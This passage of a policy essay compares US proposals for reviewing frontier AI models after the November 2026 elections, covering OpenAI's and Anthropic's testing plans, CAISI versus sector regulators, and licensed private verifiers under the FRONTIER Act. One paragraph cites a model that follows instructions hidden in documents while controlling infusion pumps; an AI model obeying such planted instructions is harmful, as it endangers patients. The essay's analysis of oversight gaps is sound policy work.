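The blueprint would also let developers share models with outside evaluators, such as the British institute, before or during CAISI's review. This would allow an independent second check before release.

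Anthropic made a different proposal eight days later. According to Khan, it favours a testing system like the FAA's for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Both companies therefore support compulsory testing, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails.

### Who should do the reviewing

The case for a single safety reviewer is that one good test of a model can serve every product built on it, and the few people able to design such a test can work in one place. OpenAI adds that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match.

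The best objection to a single reviewer is that every product inherits whatever that reviewer misses. Khan points out that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests and rely partly on their measurements, so the industry could influence what counts as dangerous without writing the law. She would still involve the companies, because they employ most of the experts, but she wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. She also worries that a new institution would have to test models, set standards, certify assessors and invent new measurements all at once.

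There is a strong case for sector regulators to handle all the harms that the safety reviewer leaves out. OpenAI's blueprint defines safety as protection against catastrophe, and Khan notes that it omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harm. The House bills define safety similarly. Regulators of medicine, banking and employment already deal with many of these harms, and they can consider how people actually use a product. But they usually have power over the product's seller, not the model's developer, and a medical regulator has no reason to employ someone who can judge how well a model can hack. If every regulator tried to acquire that authority and expertise, a dozen of them might run the same test on the same model.

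The number of AI rules in a sector doesn't show whether its regulators cover the risks. Older laws often apply to AI without mentioning it, as American device law does to diagnostic software, so a sector with many AI products and few AI rules may still be protected. A sector can also have a gap even when more than one regulator is interested in AI, as recruitment does in Britain. Counting rules can help identify where to look for gaps, but finding one requires checking who must examine a particular risk, such as a wrong dose.

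A two-level division would combine a reviewer for models with regulators for products. In a loose sense any of these bills would create one, because the product regulators would keep their current roles, but the bills don't connect the two levels. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers' reports go to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who asks for them, while a product regulator such as the FDA would have no right to see the full reports. The FDA could read the public version, but the developer may black out its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the reviewer of a medical product would particularly want to understand. Adding a sentence that requires the Under Secretary to send relevant findings to sector regulators would help a good deal.

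The harder objection to two levels of review is that some dangers arise only when a model is used in a particular product. A model that sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents may be tolerable in a chat window but deadly when it controls infusion pumps. Each reviewer may then leave the problem to the other. Sharing reports makes this less likely, but someone still needs authority over dangers that neither reviewer covers, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't assign it to anyone.

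Supporters of licensed private reviewers can point to pay and speed. A private firm can match AI companies' salaries, which CAISI would struggle to do even with $100 million a year. Each verifier would also propose its own methods, so the government would not depend on a single test. To guard against lax verifiers, the bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

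However, the variety of methods is of limited value because each developer needs only one verifier. Any given model therefore gets one set of methods, chosen by the company that pays for it. Landau's argument for redundancy applies only when different reviewers examine the same model. The largest developers would also have the annual compliance auditor, but the auditor and the verifier would both report on whether the company followed its plan, duplicating work without providing a second opinion on whether the model is safe. The bill does not specify whether one firm could do both jobs.

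Verifiers would also face little risk of being sued. The bill protects a licensed verifier from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, keeping verifiers careful depends almost entirely on the threat of losing their licence.

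Khan mainly objects that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to do itself, and she counts only about five frontier developers. At the bill's minimum of two reports a year each, they would need about ten a year, which is hardly enough to support a competitive market. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Khan accepts that the volume could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, so a mixture of government and private assessors might be reasonable. For now, paying a few dozen government experts properly seems simpler than creating an industry of private assessors and an office to supervise it.

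### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

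Politico reported that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which would remove much of the danger of a period without rules. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models.

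In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale also predicts more investigations. It expects lawmakers to ask what testing CAISI, now called CAISSI, still does, and whether staff changes have weakened its capacity and independence. The answers should matter to anyone drafting a bill, since several proposals assume that the centre can take on much more work.

Responsibility for AI review is also divided within Congress. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Four of its sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill would send reports on verifiers and emergency orders to that committee but not to the Science Committee. The Science Committee's own bill would put the testing centre in NIST. This fits Doran's theory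 that the boundaries between committees reappear in the agencies those committees create.

A single committee on AI could draft a law that covers both the model and the products built on it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. In November, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of him, and Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.
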